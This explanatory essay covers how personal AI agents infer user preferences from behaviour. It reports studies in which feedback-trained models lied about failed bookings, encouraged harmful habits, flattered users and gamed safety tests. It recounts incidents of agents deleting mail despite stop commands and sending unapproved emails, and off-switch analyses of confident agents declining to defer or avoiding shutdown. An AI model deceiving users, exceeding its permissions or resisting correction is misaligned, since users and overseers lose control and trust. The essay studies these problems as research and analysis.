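When developers train a model on users' reactions, the model becomes more likely to do whatever gets better reactions, even if it helps nobody. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how strong this effect could become by repeatedly training a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to produce more of the responses that simulated users liked and fewer of those they disliked.

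In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the user should travel at all. In another setting, modeled on therapy, it learned to encourage users' harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users rewarded this encouragement, the model learned to identify those users from their background and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for *sycophancy*, or excessive agreement with users, showed no difference from the original model.

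Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior but raised the model's test scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the lies, but the trained model talked users out of their trips instead. These results show what such training can produce but not how often it would, because language models played the users and the researchers chose settings that would reward bad behavior.

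A milder version of the problem reached real users a few months later. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flatter people, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought the ratings had probably contributed, but didn't isolate their effect. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

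The update had done well in automated tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt it was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. The company promised to add sycophancy tests and to block releases over such problems even when user trials looked good. These changes should make a sycophantic model easier to catch, but they don't change which responses people give a thumbs-up.

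*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a similar problem in a model trained to get "Love" reactions, which began to overuse phrases like "bye, sending love!" The share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Giving the reactions less weight in training held that share to 2.0% and avoided the repetitive goodbyes.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) used predicted user reactions as one of several scores for choosing between possible chatbot responses, rather than training on them directly. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, but rarely when the chatbot asked a clarifying question. A personal agent trained on such ratings could learn to stop checking with its user. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several user behaviors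 over different periods, so that developers can see which one a model is exploiting and penalize it.

Knowing about the user can also make a model more agreeable without further training. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on messages that invited them to agree when they shouldn't. Adding a short profile of the user just before the message increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Leaving out the profile when a user needs correcting would avoid this increase but lose personalization for that task. People comparing responses in the same study only slightly preferred the more agreeable ones, often in cases where agreement was appropriate, so people don't simply reward flattery.

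An agreeable agent is especially risky for someone who already discounts bad news. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that an observer can't detect some biases from actions alone. Suppose a user recognizes only three-quarters of their good meals as good, whatever the restaurant, and never mistakes a bad meal for a good one. They will choose restaurants exactly as an unbiased person would in a town where every restaurant served good meals three-quarters as often.

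Confirmation bias, which leads people to discount evidence against what they already believe, can keep someone choosing a worse option forever. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can detect a strong form of it by making the person's favorite option fail several times in a row and checking whether they switch, as an unbiased person would. A personal agent shouldn't cause bad experiences to test its user, but it could occasionally suggest a different restaurant and ask how it was.

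### Replies that someone else set out to get

A user's actions can mislead an agent when somebody else provoked them. Suppose a stranger posing as a courier asks about a delivery, and the user replies, "What parcel?" An agent that ranks senders by how often the user answers might start treating the stranger as a trusted contact. Checking who wrote the reply wouldn't prevent this, because the user did write it. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) describes a related problem, in which content an agent reads for its user enters its memory and influences later tasks.

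The agent should store the reply with the message that prompted it, and conclude only that the user answered. Before it trusts a sender, it should require something the sender can't easily arrange, such as the user adding them to a contact list. This precaution is sensible but untested. It would limit the damage even when the agent doesn't recognize a deception, but it would also make the agent slower to recognize genuine new contacts.

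### Habits that outlast their reasons

Suppose a user accepted 95 of 100 invitations from a project team, then declined the next five after the project ended. An agent that weights every invitation equally still estimates a 90% chance that they will accept the next one (95 out of 105). If it halves the weight of older invitations after every five new ones, the estimate falls to about 48%. But an agent that discounts all old evidence may forget preferences that matter only once a year, such as which accountant should get the tax papers.

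An agent that gradually forgets old habits will adapt too slowly when someone close to the user dies. If it reminds the user every Saturday to order flowers for their mother, even one reminder after her death is too many. Condolence messages come from other people, so they can't establish what the user wants, but they are reason enough to pause the reminders because a mistaken pause does little harm. A new job changes many habits at once, so the agent could ask the user which of its old conclusions still apply.

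An agent can benefit from remembering what no longer applies. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes a memory system that marks withdrawn preferences as retracted instead of deleting them. In one example, this let an agent recognize three paraphrases of a withdrawn preference and avoid acting on it. But marking old preferences may not be enough. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for agent memory, includes cases where an outdated memory affected the answer even though the agent recognized the newer one.

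A conclusion can also become misleading when the task changes, even if the user doesn't. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user said something like "you don't need to keep asking me." The agent wrote a note for future sessions and then faced simulated tasks with much higher stakes, such as changing a payment configuration, where it should have checked first.

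Without notes, agents took unsafe actions in fewer than 1% of cases. With notes, the rate was 66–81% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 35–58% for Claude Opus 4.7, depending on the type of task. A model classified 93% of the notes as broader than what the user had said. Giving agents the original conversation instead of a note usually helped, but they still acted unsafely in 10–60% of cases. Better notes would therefore solve only part of the problem, and Liang and colleagues do not solve the rest.

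Notes about a user's feelings caused similar mistakes. After a user had asked for kindness about a painful event, Sonnet 4.6 preferred that user's weaker poem to a better one 55% of the time, up from 21%.

The users in these experiments had at least said what they wanted. An agent that infers a rule from habits alone has even less information about where the rule stops applying.

### Inferences that cost the user money

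Even a correct inference can work against the user. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on identical requests for 32 invented users who differed in wealth, employment, health, recent life events and neighborhood. For a request such as "I have a meeting in Chicago," the agent recommended five options from a fixed list of 200. Other tasks involved health insurance and graduate programs. Prices were the same for everyone, so only the agent's selection could vary.

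Eight models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every type of decision that produced reliable results. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps overall, averaging $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance. Wealthier people may want a better seat or more coverage, so these gaps aren't necessarily harmful.

Tailoring recommendations to a user's inferred wealth is harder to defend when the user asks for the cheapest option. Given that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $128 to low-income users and $336 to wealthy ones. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Opus 4.8. Agents rarely mentioned that they had considered anything besides price.

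The agents could infer the user's wealth from email, even without a profile that stated it. Reading less email sometimes widened the gap. With Opus 4.8, the gap for flights was $248 after two emails and $59 with access to the full inbox. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that other messages dilute the financial information, which Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always read first. Most of this evidence would be in messages the user received, such as an investment statement, but an agent could draw the same conclusion from what its user buys.

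The researchers tested several remedies:

| Remedy | Effect |
|---|---|
| Block financial information | Gaps of $92–198 for flights fell to between −$1 and $17 |
| Block employment information | Most gaps remained, and GPT-5.5's gap for insurance rose from $122 to $171 a month |
| Set a maximum price | Gaps nearly disappeared for most capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash |

A price limit may work better than the word "cheapest," which an agent might interpret as the cheapest option that this user would like. The study used invented people and single requests, and didn't test an instruction to ignore wealth. The study calls the problem "adversarial delegation," but the experiment gave the agents no reason to favor sellers. The agents may have misjudged what wealthier users wanted.

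### What caused the reported incidents?

On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the AI agent OpenClaw to suggest which messages in her inbox to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to," but it started deleting messages. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, describes a screenshot in which Yue tells it to stop several times between 6:01 and 6:03 PM as it continues. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she had to run to her computer to stop it.

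Yue said her instruction to wait had been lost. The same process had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was too large for the model's working memory, so the software compressed the earlier conversation into a summary that left out the instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records this as Yue's own account.

The lost instruction doesn't explain why the agent ignored Yue's commands to stop. She had also already removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find, though she said in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that she might have missed something. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it said that it did and that it had violated the instruction. This is weak evidence, because her question mentioned the instruction and a language model can produce a plausible confession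 that doesn't reflect why it acted. Still, nothing suggests that the agent deleted the messages because of something it had inferred from her past behavior.

Other incidents are harder to explain. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* cites a Bloomberg report that OpenClaw sent over 500 unsolicited messages from the account of Chris Boyd, a software engineer. In The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026), investor Katie Jacobs Stanton says Instinct sent a harmless email on her behalf. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) reports one user's claim that ChatGPT contacted the FBI from their Gmail account.

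| Incident | Likely cause | Did inference from behavior cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw deletes Yue's mail | An instruction lost in a summary | Probably not |
| OpenClaw sends Boyd's contacts messages | Unclear | No evidence of it |
| Instinct sends Stanton's email | Unclear | Unknown |
| Instinct sends Bhatia's reply early | No clear rule about final approval | Possibly, if it took work on the draft as approval |
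| ChatGPT emails the FBI | Unclear, and the event itself is only alleged | Unknown |

Limits set outside the conversation, such as account permissions, would prevent some of these accidents whatever their cause. If Yue's mail account had let the agent read messages but not delete them, losing the instruction would have done no harm. Such limits are useful even for agents that keep their instructions. SmarterArticles reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found agents exceeding their authority in 19.2% of test runs.

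None of these incidents clearly involves an agent acting on a wrong conclusion about its user's habits. That doesn't show that such mistakes are rare, because people notice 500 unwanted messages immediately but may never notice that a newsletter has stopped arriving.

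## What should an agent do when behavior and instructions disagree?

Suppose a user told their agent in March to put every issue of a newsletter at the top of the inbox, and has since deleted nine in ten issues unopened. The agent could keep following the instruction, start hiding the newsletter, or ask the user. The deletions may mean the instruction is out of date, but the user may have intended all along to see every subject line and delete most of the issues.

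Another user might tell an agent to check with them before sending any email, then approve two hundred drafts in a row without changing a word. Their behavior suggests the checks are a waste of time, but the instruction still requires them.

### When inferring works better than obeying

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a simple version of this problem. A person gives a robot one order at a time. The robot tries to do what is best for the person but doesn't know what the person values, so it uses the noisy-choice model to treat each order as evidence of those values. It can then carry out the order or do something else.

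Each action has features, such as a flight's price and number of stops, and the person's preferences are weights on those features. The robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far and picks the action that scores best. Its *autonomy advantage* is the average extra value it produces compared with a robot that always obeys:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\,[\,R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{person's order})\,]$$

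A robot that infers what a person wants can do better than an obedient robot only by sometimes disobeying, because whenever it obeys, both do equally well. Milli and colleagues proved that if the robot's model is right, the best inferring robot never does worse on average than an obedient one, and does better unless the person's orders are always perfect. As it learns, it comes to follow orders only when they are the best choice. People who make more mistakes eventually gain more from such a robot, but it takes longer to learn what they want.

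The result reverses if the model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a user has ordered twenty flights, always cheap ones with at most one stop. They now order an expensive flight with two stops, although a cheap direct one leaves at the same time. An agent that infers preferences from past behavior would conclude that the user had clicked the wrong row, and would book the direct flight instead. That is probably right if the user cares only about price, stops and departure time. But if one of the stops is in the city where their daughter lives, and the agent's model doesn't account for wanting to see her, the user loses the chance to visit.

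In simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that simply obeyed. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made robots more obedient than necessary, but these robots still did better than robots that simply obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

They also suggest a way for the robot to detect that its model is bad. The robot obeys its first ten orders, and for each one checks whether any preferences it can represent would explain that order. If it often finds none, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, a robot with this check did better than an ordinary inferring robot when the model was missing features, and no worse when it wasn't.

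The robot in this model can't ask questions, which makes disobedience look more useful than it is. A travel agent that asks "Did you mean the flight with two stops?" catches the wrong click and still gets the user to their daughter. The model also treats an order only as evidence of what the person values, the same way it would treat a deletion.

### An agent that is sure has no reason to ask

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) adds the option of asking. A robot can act immediately, do nothing, or propose the action and let a person approve it or switch the robot off. If the person always makes the right choice, proposing the action is never worse than the alternatives, because the person approves it when it is good for them and stops it when it isn't.

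*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which an assistant called Rob might book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob doesn't know how much the booking is worth to her and considers every value in some range equally likely. The last row of the table extends the example to an agent that is sure she wants the hotel.

| Possible value of the booking to Alice | Expected value of booking without asking | Expected value of asking first | Gain from asking |
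|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The gain equals the chance Alice would refuse multiplied by the average harm her refusal prevents. In the first row, that is 0.4 × 20 = 8. As Rob grows more confident that she wants the hotel, the gain shrinks to zero. If asking has any downside, Rob will stop asking before the gain reaches zero.

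An agent that defers only because people's reactions are informative will stop deferring once it is confident that it has learned all it can from them, whether or not it is right. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this objection, called *fully updated deference*, as a response by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, to Russell's research group. An agent that expects to become confident later may also have a reason to avoid being stopped now.

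The objection is especially relevant to a personal agent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that in their model, the person's decision about the switch is the only source of information about what they want. If a robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what the person wants from that source, and then decide for itself. A mailbox is such a source, and after reading ten years of someone's email, an agent could become so confident about their wishes that asking them seems pointless.

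Asking the user to confirm an action is sometimes pointless, as when the agent archives a receipt. The danger is that an agent can skip asking because it is wrongly confident about what the user wants. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes scenarios in which an error in a robot's reward function removes its incentive to follow a shutdown command. Carey argues for relying on something easier to get right than the robot's entire model of what people value, such as one small verified component. In an email agent, that component could be a check in the mail program that blocks sending until the user approves.

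People's answers can be wrong too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. An agent can also have reason not to defer to adults. For the case in the second row of the table, Neth calculates that Rob does better by booking without asking if Alice gives the wrong answer more than about 1.2% of the time, and most people misread questions more often than that. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also proves that with imperfectly rational people, an agent will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

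An agent may also decline to ask because it knows more than the user. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent with information the person lacks will sometimes avoid being switched off, even when the person is perfectly rational. Letting the agent and the person exchange a limited amount of information can make the agent defer less. An agent may often be in this position, for example when it has read forty messages about a meeting and the user has read two.

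### When to act and when to ask

The trade-off can be reduced to a simple rule. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent has correctly inferred what the user wants, $L$ the cost of acting on a wrong inference, and $c$ the cost of asking. Acting without asking has an expected cost of $(1-p)L$, so it beats asking when

$$(1-p)L < c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

If asking costs 1 unit, say a few seconds of the user's attention, the required confidence depends on the stakes.

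| Action | Cost if wrong ($L$) | Confidence needed to act without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Archive a message | 2 | 0.5 |
| Decline a meeting | 20 | 0.95 |
| Delete a contract | 200 | 0.995 |

An agent that sees a 0.54 probability that the user doesn't want the newsletter could archive the next issue, but that probability is far too low to justify any action with a loss of 20 if the agent is wrong.

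The rule assumes that $p$ is accurate. If an agent is confident only because its model of the user is wrong, it would apply the rule correctly and still make a bad decision. It is also hard to verify that an agent meets a high threshold. To be 95% sure that it makes fewer than one mistake in 200, an agent would need a record of about 600 similar decisions without an error. Few people ever delete 600 contracts, so the agent should ask before an action like that, however confident it is.

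The rule also assumes that the user answers promptly and correctly. If asking still leads to the wrong action with probability $e$, perhaps because the user approves requests without reading them, the threshold falls to $1 - e - c/L$. With $e = 0.05$, the agent could delete the contract at 0.945 confidence. So the less carefully a user reads the questions, the more the agent may do without asking, which is Neth's result in another form. It would be better to ask fewer, clearer questions.

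An agent can also go wrong by treating each decision separately. Suppose it infers that its user doesn't want to see sales pitches, and fifty will arrive this month. If the inference is wrong, it is probably wrong for all fifty, and archiving them does 100 units of harm. Asking one question about all of them still does only 1. The agent would therefore need to be 0.99 confident to skip the question, although 0.5 was enough for a single message. This is a strong reason to ask once about a standing arrangement.

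The agent can also lower $L$. If it tells the user and moves the contract to a folder that keeps files for 30 days, the loss from a mistake might be 2 units instead of 200. This is often more practical than trying to become 99.5% certain.

The computer scientist Eric Horvitz used a fuller version of this reasoning in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His LookOut system read email in Microsoft Outlook and estimated whether the user wanted to schedule something. Besides acting or asking, it could do nothing. If the user would gain $B$ from the agent's help, doing nothing loses the user $pB$ on average, so asking is better than doing nothing only when $p > c/B$. With $c = 1$, $B = 4$ and $L = 2$, an agent should leave the user alone when $p$ is below 0.25, ask between 0.25 and 0.5, and act above 0.5. Users of Maes's mail agent set its two thresholds by hand, whereas Horvitz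 derived his from costs and benefits.

### Permission is not just another cost

Under the rule, an agent may do anything if it is confident enough. An agent that is 99.9% sure its user would like to resign from a committee could send the resignation, even though the user never gave it permission to, provided that a mistake would be less than 1,000 times as bad as asking a question. A designer could add a large penalty for acting without permission, but if the penalty applies only when the agent guesses wrong, no finite penalty would stop an agent that is confident enough. If the penalty applies even when the guess is right, a large enough benefit could still outweigh it, and the agent itself would estimate that benefit.

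In a better design, the agent checks whether it has permission before comparing the downsides of its options. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes this kind of structure for shutdown and other safety problems. It proves that no single reward score can make an agent meet a standard set of criteria for accepting correction in every environment where people can switch the agent off and it can tamper with its own reward. Its design therefore uses several scores and ranks safety above the task, so no amount of task success can make up for breaking a safety constraint.

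For a personal agent, this would mean using the rule only to choose among actions the user has allowed, whether in words or through the kind of implied authority that courts recognize. For any other action, the agent can ask or leave it alone. This strict limit will sometimes stop the agent from doing something the user would have welcomed. It also won't work if the user's permissions are so narrow that the agent has to ask about everything.

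Under this design, if the user's behavior suggests that the agent should do less than instructed, the agent can usually do less without new permission, at least for long enough to ask, but it needs the user's agreement to do more than instructed.

| Instruction | Later behavior | What the agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Accept this colleague's invitations | The user has started canceling the meetings | Hold the next invitation and ask |
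| Decline sales pitches | The user writes back warmly to one vendor | Leave that vendor's messages alone and ask whether to make an exception |
| Put every issue of the newsletter first | The user deletes most issues unread | Keep doing it, and ask once whether it is still useful |
| Check with me before sending | The user approves two hundred drafts unchanged | Keep checking, and offer to stop for one kind of message |

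Doing less isn't always safe. If the user has told the agent to pay the rent every month, holding a payment because the user behaved oddly could cost them a late fee. The agent should ask before the payment is due and pay if it hears nothing, because the instruction still stands.

### What developers tell their models

Two leading developers have published rules relevant to this question. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (January 2026 version), Claude should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and should consider goals and standards that the user hasn't stated. But it shouldn't actively do something other than what the user requested unless explicitly asked. During long tasks, it should look for ways to avoid waiting for people, such as making its choices easy to reverse. It should be especially careful just before a destructive action, when a pause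 is most likely to be worth the delay. This last piece of guidance is close to the act-or-ask rule with $L$ at its highest.

OpenAI's September 2025 Model Spec also calls for considering the intent behind instructions, not just their literal wording. For agents, it requires a scope of autonomy that the user has agreed to, including which side effects are acceptable and when to stop for approval, so its approach is closer to checking permission first.

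In both documents, unstated wishes mostly affect how a model carries out a request. Neither document would justify canceling a subscription just because the user seems tired of it. But these documents describe what developers want from their models, and experiments are a better guide to what agents do.

### What coding agents do when the evidence conflicts

Programmers often change files while an agent is working on them, so coding agents regularly face conflicts between what users say and what they do. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found that users made changes in 59% of the real coding sessions they analyzed. For their benchmark, SWE-Touch, they gave nine models 200 software problems to fix. When an agent reached the relevant code, a simulated user made a small, plausible edit there that conflicted with the task, and sent a message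 about it. This could happen up to three times.

The edits reduced the share of problems solved by 7.7 percentage points on average. GPT 5.5 lost only 1.3 points and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8, while Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. Harmless edits changed the average by only 0.1 points in the seven models tested with them, so the interruption itself did not cause the drop.

Tan and colleagues examined runs where a model failed with the user's edit but had solved the same problem without it. In 63.3% of these runs, the agent left the user's conflicting code in place. The figure was above 70% for three models but only 17.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, which more often replaced the edit with a wrong fix of its own. Models that changed or removed the edit more often tended to lose less performance.

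The user's actions affected the agents more than the user's words did. In a test with four models, sending the messages without changing any code shifted results by −2 to +3 points. Changing the code without sending a message lowered results for every model, by up to 9.5 points.

Keeping the user's code counts as a failure in SWE-Touch because the researchers designed each edit to be wrong. A real user who edits a file after describing a task may have changed their mind, and the edit would then be better evidence of what they want than the original description. The best response would often be to point out that the edit conflicts with the task and ask which to follow. SWE-Touch scores only whether the final code passes its tests, so an agent gets no credit for asking a good question.

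In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a conflict between old habits and new instructions. They asked four coding agents to add a feature that could be written in two equally correct ways, such as returning an ID as a number or as text. With no examples to follow, the agents nearly always made the same choice. When all the existing code made the other choice, they followed it in 359 of 360 trials. The task told them to follow the code's conventions, which makes this result less surprising.

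The researchers then asked for the option that none of the existing code used, and gave two of the agents different kinds of guidance.

| Guidance | Trials in which the agent used the new option and the code worked |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 60 |
| An example of the new option | 38 of 60 |
| A written rule | 59 of 60 |
| Both | 60 of 60 |

The written rule named the option and included a statement that the rule took precedence over the existing code. A rule without that statement might have done worse, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test one. The lack of such a statement may help explain the results of SWE-Touch, where the task description didn't cover what to do if the user's own edits conflicted with it. A user who wants their agent to stop writing "Yours sincerely" should probably add "even though my old emails end that way."

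Examples in closely related files also had far more influence than examples elsewhere. Agents adopted the less common option 96% of the time when three files for the same part of the program used it, but 4% of the time when the three files were for a similar but separate part. An email agent with a comparable tendency would copy the user's earlier letters to the same person and ignore letters to others. That is sensible for a sign-off, but it could also make the agent repeat an old mistake with that person. Both studies concern code, where tests can determine whether the result works, and no such test exists for a letter to a friend.

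### Asking first and correcting later

An agent that asks only when it is unsure will never ask about a preference it wrongly believes it knows. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with PAHF, a system developed at Meta. Before acting, the agent searches its memory for a relevant preference and asks the user if it finds none. After acting, it updates its memory if the user corrects it.

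In one example, the agent asks Kate which drink she prefers, and she says Coke. The next day it brings her a Coke, but she explains that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. On the third day it brings her tea, but she now prefers coffee. The agent had no reason to ask on either later day because it thought it knew the answer.

Liang and colleagues show why an agent needs both to ask questions and to learn from corrections. If a user's preferences change and the agent never learns from corrections, its mistakes grow in proportion to the number of tasks. If it updates after the first mistake, it makes at most about one mistake per change. Questions help when a request is unclear from the start. If each question has four equally informative answers, two questions reduce the chance of error to about one in sixteen. In simulated household and shopping tasks, PAHF did better than agents that had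 no memory or used only one of the two steps.

The guarantee of one mistake per change depends on the user noticing the mistake and correcting it. Kate can see that she has the wrong drink, but a user may never notice that an agent has declined an invitation. One mistake may also be too many if the agent deletes a contract. So learning from corrections suits actions that are visible and easy to undo. For other actions, the agent should sometimes check a preference with the user even when it is certain.

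Questions annoy people too, and users differ in how many they will tolerate. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can learn these differences from experience. Their benchmark, MemPABench, has four simulated users, based on characters from two television comedies with identifying details removed. Each user has 14 preferences about how an agent should help, such as whether it should ask before acting, and these can differ between work and personal life. The users never state their preferences and only react to what the agent does. Over four simulated months, each user has 99 sessions with the agent and changes five preferences.

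| What the agent had | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 45.2% |
| No memory | 49.6% |
| Three systems that search past conversations | About 50% |
| A file of notes that it reads in full | 59.2% |

Agents that were told the right preference chose correctly almost every time, so the difficulty lay in learning it from reactions. The search systems often stored the evidence but failed to retrieve it. In one case, all three systems had saved a user's objection to an unprompted reminder, but none retrieved it when the agent next had to decide whether to contact the user, and the agent chose to reach out often.

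The file of notes worked better but led agents to apply preferences too widely. When a preference differed between work and personal life, agents with the file got both right 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% for agents with no memory. One user asked for one task at a time in a personal conversation, and agents then usually handled work tasks the same way, though the user wanted those organized together. If a user had been relaxed about messages to coworkers, the same mistake could lead an agent to message the user's family without asking.

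MemPABench counts an agent as correct if it stops asking questions when the user would prefer that. This is reasonable for questions about wording or level of detail, but irritation at a confirmation request is weak evidence that the user has given up the right to refuse. They may dislike the timing, or being asked five times in an hour, and still want a say before anything goes out in their name. An agent that notices the irritation could save its questions for one daily message.
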